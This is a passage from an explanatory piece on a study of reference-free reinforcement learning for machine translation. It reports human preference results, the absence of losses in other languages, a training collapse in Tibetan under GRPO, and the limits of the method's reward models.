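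Most of the gains were too small for readers to notice. Annotators compared 50 pairs of translations in each of four languages without knowing which model wrote each one. In Traditional Chinese, they preferred the trained model in 68% of pairs and the original in 8%. In Turkish, Bengali and Polish, where chrF++ had risen by 2 points or less, they showed no significant preference.

The training also did not damage other languages. In 39 tests on French, Hindi and Russian, the largest loss was 0.16 points. This looks better than RIVAL's German results, but the reward is probably not the reason. The researchers froze the original model and trained only a small set of added parameters, and supervised training done the same way caused only one clear loss.

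Long training was riskier. Without early stopping, the Tibetan score fell below 2 chrF++ points in the 10,000-step run. By the time it collapsed, all the outputs in a group had nearly the same reward, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, tiny differences in reward produced large updates.

This method is also "reference-free" only in its last stage. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues acknowledge that both parts of their reward were trained on large collections of translated text. The reward may be unreliable for a language missing from those collections, and such a language is also likely to have few references. For languages that do have translators, the saving is modest. Neither method brought significant gains with fewer than 500 sentences, and the two performed almost equally at 500, so a team that can pay for a few hundred translations has little reason to avoid references.
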